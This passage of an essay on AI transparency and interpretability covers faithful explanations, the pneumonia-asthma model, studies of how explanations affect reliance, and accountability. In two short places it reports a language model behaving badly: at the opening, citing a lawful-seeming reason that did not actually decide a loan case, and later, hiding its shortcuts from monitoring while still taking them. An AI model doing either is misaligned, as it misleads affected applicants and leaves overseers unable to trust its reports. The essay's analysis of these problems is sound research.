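The opposite problem, a reason that looks lawful but is unfaithful, is harder to detect. In Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, a language model cited the debt ratio when refusing an application that differed from an approved one only in a sentence about religion. If a bank copied that rationale into a letter, the reason would be specific, easy to understand and lawful in itself. The applicant could confirm that her debt ratio was as stated, but she would have no sign that it hadn't decided her case.

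This letter would breach the European court's standard because it wouldn't describe the principles actually applied, but someone would have to discover the breach. In CK's case, the false information was easy to notice because it described her credit as good when the operator had just refused her. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her an equally false account that agreed with the refusal, neither she nor the Vienna court would have had that warning.

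Lipton asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". To test the language model's explanation, an investigator could remove the sentence about religion and run the application again many times, since the model's answers vary. The investigator would need access to the same version of the model and a record of exactly what it received. Data protection authorities in the EU can already demand the information they need for their investigations, but they can't obtain this record if the bank didn't keep it.

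## What transparency is for and whether it delivers

An investigator who checks a bank's letter wants to know whether one rationale is faithful. Developers, doctors and physicists want other things from transparency, and they need different knowledge to get them. Six purposes come up most often:

| Purpose | Who has to know what | Transparency needed | How interpretability is meant to supply it |
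|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | The developer: how each input affects the output over many cases | Decomposability, or run transparency for a fault in one run | Readable weights, curves or circuits, and logs |
| Justified trust | The user: when the model is likely to be right | Perhaps none, if good test records exist | Reasons that look sensible to an expert |
| Fairness | The auditor: whether a forbidden factor, or a stand-in for it, affects decisions | Functional transparency | Rules or importance scores that expose the factor |
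| Scientific explanation | The scientist: how the model gets its results and what its parts correspond to in nature | Functional and structural transparency | A mechanism that people can follow |
| Contesting a decision | The person affected: which facts decided the case | A faithful rationale | Counterfactuals or a list of the main factors |
| Accountability | The regulator or court: who chose what, and whether the system behaves as promised | Records of training and of single runs | Documentation, and models that auditors can read |

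Trust is the purpose least closely tied to transparency. Lipton points out that trust can depend on which cases a model gets right as well as how many. Suppose two models each judge 90 of 100 loan applications correctly. One misjudges ten that an experienced loan officer would also have misjudged, so the bank loses nothing by letting it decide alone. The other misjudges ten that any officer would have judged correctly, so the bank should keep an officer to check it. The bank can tell the two models apart by comparing their errors, without examining how either one works.

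Judging whether a formula is fair takes more than checking its inputs. An auditor who reads the bank's formula can see that it doesn't use religion, but if it used the applicant's district, that might act as a proxy for religion. She would also need to know how the decisions affected each group, which the formula doesn't show.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for using transparency to find errors comes from a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset, they assigned a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor 86% of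 the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. On another, their lead was only about two percentage points.

The project never used the networks on patients. A less accurate method that learned readable rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern reflected the intensive care that hospitals usually gave pneumonia patients with asthma. The researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned it too, since they were trained on the same records.

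The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network for asthma, such as retraining it without that input, but they worried about patterns they hadn't noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

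Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model made up of curves, like the EBM. They used the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model scored 0.857 on the same ranking measure, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and a large collection of decision trees (0.846). It also learned that asthma lowers risk.

Repairing such a model takes a change to one term. A patient at average risk has a score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. If the asthma term were −0.3, an otherwise average patient with asthma would have a score of −2.5 and a 7.6% chance of death. Setting the term to zero brings the chance back to 10%. A doctor who thinks that untreated asthma is dangerous could set it to +0.3, which raises the chance to 13%.

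Other patterns in the curves also looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, perhaps because those patients got care sooner. Risk jumped at about age 67, possibly because retirement had changed people's health insurance, and again at 86, which might be a real effect of how doctors treat the very old or an accident of the data. The researchers could see what the model had learned, but they needed medical knowledge to judge whether to keep it. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causes, since some would change if the model used different inputs, as the vaccination weight did. A model retrained without the asthma input might recover part of the pattern from wheezing, which was also in the records.

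Whether the asthma pattern was an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to guide treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient wants to know what would happen without that care.

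The case is weaker evidence for readable models than people often take it to be. The researchers could have run every patient through a neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk. There were only 46 inputs, so they could have tested each in turn. Patterns that depend on combinations of inputs would have been harder to find, because there are 1,035 pairs and far more sets of three. The case does show convincingly that somebody has to examine how the model behaves across many patients. An accuracy test on old records would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma pattern made the predictions more accurate.

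### What explanations do to people's decisions

The pneumonia researchers had time to study a whole model, but a doctor on a ward sees one prediction at a time, and it is much less clear that an explanation helps her. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 American clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On their own they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with an image highlighting what the model had relied on.

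Some clinicians instead got advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. This advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the model also gave explanations, which could have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance. This is discouraging for hospitals that hope explanations will protect patients from a faulty model.

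Explanations can make people more willing to follow advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations didn't improve it further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

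This effect can look like a benefit. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right 80 times, and they accept its advice 70% of the time whether or not it is right. They get 62 decisions right, 56 by accepting good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice. If explanations raise acceptance to 80%, the total rises to 68 (64 + 4). An experimenter would report that explanations had improved decisions, though people now accept 16 pieces of wrong advice instead of 14. If conditions change and the model is right only 40 times, the same rise in acceptance lowers the total from 46 to 44.

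Explanations do better when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Anyone can check a path marked on a maze by looking for places where it crosses a wall. But a highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't make the AI's answer easy to check, because a doctor who agrees that the patch matters still has to make the diagnosis.

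Reviews of many experiments give little reason to expect more. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Together, explanations seem to make people trust systems somewhat more without reliably improving their decisions. But the experiments vary greatly in task and type of explanation, so an average can hide the cases, like the mazes, where explanations work.

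Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, suggest that researchers overlooked the faults of saliency maps partly because the maps showed what everyone expected to see. Yet some of those maps help people do a task better or faster. Kim and Doshi-Velez call for studies that measure whether an explanation helps people find a fault when there is one.

### Reasons with nothing in them

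An explanation might even persuade people without containing any information. Weller worries about this when a company explains a decision in order to keep its users comfortable, and cites an experiment at a library photocopier. A researcher asked people to let them use the machine first, and 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason, 93% agreed. A real reason, "because I'm in a rush", raised this only to 94%.

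Those figures are only half of the result. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to start copying at a New York university. The researcher had either 5 or 20 pages. If that was fewer than the other person had, they counted the request as a small favour, and if it was more, as a large one. Weller gives the figures for small favours:

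| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference. The real one seemed to help, though that comparison fell just short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the mere form of a reason when little is at stake, but consider its content when more is at stake.

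The groups were small, and the effect of the empty reason amounts to five more people out of 15 who complied. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports four more studies of a similar kind. In the first, with 82 people, compliance depended on the reason given, which suggests that people do take in the content.

If the pattern holds for automated decisions, empty explanations should work best where people don't look closely, such as "recommended because of your interests" beside a film. A person refused a loan has a strong motive to read the reason but may still be unable to tell whether it is true. The photocopier experiment didn't test that ability, because none of the reasons people heard were false.

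### When transparency does harm

Even true information can cause harm, depending on who gets it. Weller's first worry is that people will use it to game the decision. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before. Suppose a bank divides an applicant's debt by her credit limit. She owes 5,000 with a limit of 10,000, so her ratio is 0.5, and the bank refuses her loan but tells her that 0.4 would have been enough. She now knows that she needs a limit of 12,500. If another lender raises her limit to that amount, the bank will approve the loan, although she is no more likely to repay it.

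Some disclosure is still worthwhile despite the risk of gaming. If an applicant responds to the notice by paying off debt, the bank should be pleased. Weller observes that people couldn't game perfect rules, because whatever they did to pass would also serve the rules' purpose, but that such rules are hard to write. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, add that attackers can exploit details of how a system works. A bank can safely publish more about its loan formula than about how it detects stolen cards.

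Transparency can also compromise privacy. If the bank justified a refusal by showing the applicant five similar borrowers who had defaulted, she might recognise one of them. Weller points out that the same person can want her own records kept private and also want to know how a system built on such records judged her.

Accurate information can leave everyone worse off, even when each person uses it sensibly. Weller illustrates this with Braess's paradox, an example from road traffic. Six cars cross a town by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, with a delay of 10 for every car on it, and a wide road, with a delay of 50 plus 1 for every car. With three cars on each route, every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83. Then all the drivers learn of a link, with a delay of 10 plus 1 per car, that lets them use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first driver to try it takes only 30 + 11 +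 40 = 81, so others follow until two cars use each of the three possible routes and every journey takes 92. No driver can then do better by changing route alone.

Being watched can also change how people decide. Weller cites the economist Andrea Prat's explanation of why American pension funds did worse in the stock market than mutual funds. Pension investors could question managers about their strategy, while mutual fund investors usually saw only the returns. Prat argues that managers whose reasoning is visible have an incentive to act as a competent manager is expected to and to ignore what they privately know. The accidental penalty in Google's training run had a similar effect on a language model, which mentioned its shortcuts less but kept taking them.

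Finally, Mei and colleagues warn that a company could use explanations that don't describe causes, such as maps of important features, to win trust that its system doesn't deserve. They doubt that such explanations are honest, but accept that experts can use them for debugging. They want explanations to be honest, suited to the user and relevant to what the user has seen the system do. Experiments suggest that honesty is the requirement users are least able to check.

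### Reaching the aims directly

If transparency is only a means, people may be able to get what they want without it. Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that aims such as justifying a model's output and preventing discrimination can each be pursued by other methods, so there is no general need to solve a problem of interpretability. Weller similarly suggests that if a self-driving car passes demanding safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, society might reasonably accept it without understanding how it drives, because people would rather have fewer deaths than more transparency.

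Kim and Doshi-Velez describe two ways to hold a system to account without understanding it. One is to measure its results before and after release, which can catch faults too small to notice in any single case. If the bank approves 60% of applicants in one group and 58% in another, nobody could distinguish the gap from chance with 100 applicants in each group, but they could with 10,000. The other is to build in a guarantee, such as designing a credit model so that a higher income never lowers the score, whatever else the model learns.

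Both methods are limited because somebody must decide in advance what to measure or guarantee. A bank that monitors race, sex and age will not notice that its model fails people who have recently changed their names. Measurements can also reveal a problem without revealing its cause. Kim and Doshi-Velez think methods that expose everything a system relies on have an advantage here, because people may find flaws they weren't looking for. The pneumonia researchers rejected their networks because they could contain flaws nobody had thought to look for. So Krishnan's argument succeeds for known, measurable aims, but transparency can still help people discover which aims to measure.

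Creel's further reply concerns artefacts, which are results that come from a fault in the system and give no information about the world. A weather forecast is easy to test directly against the next day's weather. But for many scientific simulations there is no other way to get the result, so there is nothing to compare it with. Creel gives the example of ready-made integration functions, which accept many types of data but may not treat them as the programmer expects. The function still returns a number without any warning, and the number may look plausible, so someone has to examine how the program produced it.

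### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine appears to get by without this kind of knowledge. London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. London argues that medicine should require the same kind of evidence for a diagnostic model, and that demanding an explanation could lead to avoidable deaths if hospitals chose a less accurate model to get one.

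London's comparison with drugs is strong, but it only supports using opaque models that have passed a trial in actual use, not those that have merely scored well on past data. Doctors trust a modern drug because researchers gave it to some patients and not others and compared what happened. The tests of the pneumonia models only compared predictions with old records, and the asthma pattern did well by that measure. A trial that let a model decide on admissions would probably have exposed the danger, though by harming patients with asthma.

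A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, but a model's performance depends on how a hospital records its data and how its doctors treat patients, both of which can change. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, because staff hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal. If a hospital began to enter every heart rate, the model would receive numbers unlike those it had learned from, and the earlier tests would be a poor guide to how well it would work.

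### Reliability as a ground for trust

Philosophers have turned London's kind of argument into a general theory. Durán and Formanek developed a view of reliability for simulations, which Durán (2026) extends to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency*. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm and includes technical performance, the way scientists built and used the system, and scrutiny by the wider research community.

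Durán doesn't think accuracy is enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network to label people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 identity photographs, and he reports that it was right about 95% of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán thinks someone who could trace the output to facial traits might count as justified by the standards of transparency, but his own theory would reject the system as unreliable.

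That seems to underrate transparency. One of the traits was the curve of the mouth, which depends on whether someone is smiling. Anyone who learned that the network relied on it would have good reason to ask whether the two sets of photographs had been taken in similar circumstances. In practice, with either approach, people reach the right verdict by drawing on what they already know about faces and crime, and seeing the traits would help them apply that knowledge.

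Doboszewski and Elder say more exactly when astronomers can trust a method they can't follow. The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases their own choices introduce. They should use the method only where they can test it against established results, unless its results agree with those of independent methods.

Their example of success is a search for asteroids in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers first marked 1,488 asteroid trails, which were used to train a neural network. The network then searched the full archive and flagged 2,487 possible new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. The network's opacity did no damage because people could look at each picture and discard the mistakes, which made up almost a third of the flagged trails.

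In a second example, a model trained on one set of simulated universes could estimate a universe's density of matter to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a second set of simulations, and a model trained on the second set failed on the first. Testing only on galaxies from the same simulations as the training data would not have revealed this problem. Because the network is opaque, the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the simulations differ in some important way or the network had learned a quirk of one of them.

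Reliability and transparency thus depend on each other more than the debate suggests. A model's record of success justifies trusting it in new cases that resemble the old ones, but someone has to judge whether they do. Knowing what the model relies on is one of the best ways to judge this, though independent checks can also work. The banks, courts and hospitals that use models often have no such check; a bank, for example, never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

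### Opaque models that only make suggestions

In some uses of machine learning, the output doesn't need to be trustworthy. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity is harmless when a network only suggests where to look. The argument relies on an old distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, as long as she then tests it properly.

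In his first case, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from a knot's geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This convinced them that a connection existed. They then identified the three geometric properties that most affected the predictions and used them to form a conjecture. The first version had counterexamples, but they proved a revised one. Readers can assess the proof without knowing that a network was involved.

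The second case is predicting where aftershocks will occur. The best existing theory scored 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a neural network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. None of the three was among the network's inputs. The researchers could then build those quantities into a theory and test it in the ordinary way.

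The knot researchers learned which inputs their network was sensitive to. Duede argues that they could have learned this by trying combinations of inputs, so it involved no knowledge of the network's inner logic. That is right, but it means the opaque network was useful partly because people could study its behaviour.

One of Creel's examples shows a limit to Duede's distinction. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using neural networks to decide which particle collisions to keep. The detectors record about 600 million collisions a second, and the physicists can store about 100 of them. A network that chooses them makes no scientific claim and in that sense only suggests where to look, but the rejected collisions are lost permanently. If the network systematically discards the signs of some unknown particle, no later test will reveal it. Some physicists have called the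 prospect "a nightmare". Duede's argument works when people can test the suggestions they receive and lose little by missing the others. Employers who use a model to pick ten applicants out of a thousand for interview are in a position more like the collider example than the knot example, because they don't interview the applicants the model rejects.

### A double standard for machines

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics demand more of machines than of people. Courts accept reasons stated in terms of beliefs and aims, and don't ask judges what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should give explanations at the same level, and that it would be unreasonable to insist on seeing their inner workings as well.

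The reasons people give for their decisions are often unfaithful too, but three differences justify asking more of machines. First, a biased loan officer affects only the people who come to her desk, while a biased model affects every applicant at every branch, all in the same direction. Second, people can question an officer, and her employer can hold her responsible for a false answer. Third, some checks are much easier on a machine, so it makes sense to demand the evidence they provide. An investigator can rerun a model on an altered application, but can't make an officer forget the original and decide again.

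The comparison also points to what human judgment can add. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* describes a hypothetical security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard reviews the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The guard can do this without understanding the model, but must be able to see the same scene and have time to look. Much of the paper's case for relying on trained judgment depends on those two conditions. A loan officer who reviews a predicted default has no equivalent of the video. In the experiment with biased diagnostic advice, trained clinicians had the patient's details and still made errors by following the model.

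### Seeing and governing

Even people who understand a system completely may be unable to change it. In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that seeing inside a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and propose building accountability around those limitations.

If the imaginary bank published its formula, everybody could see that it takes off 0.8 points for a late payment, but an applicant who thought this too harsh would have no more power to change it than before. She would still need a regulator able to order a change, a court that would hear her, or another bank to go to. The insurer that used nH Predict kept using it even though it knew how often patients won their appeals.

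Power without information is no better, since a regulator can't correct a fault that nobody has found. Even with both, someone still has to decide what the system ought to do. Kim and Doshi-Velez observe that every method of accountability assumes some definition of fairness or safety, and they think the public and its representatives, not engineers, should choose that definition.
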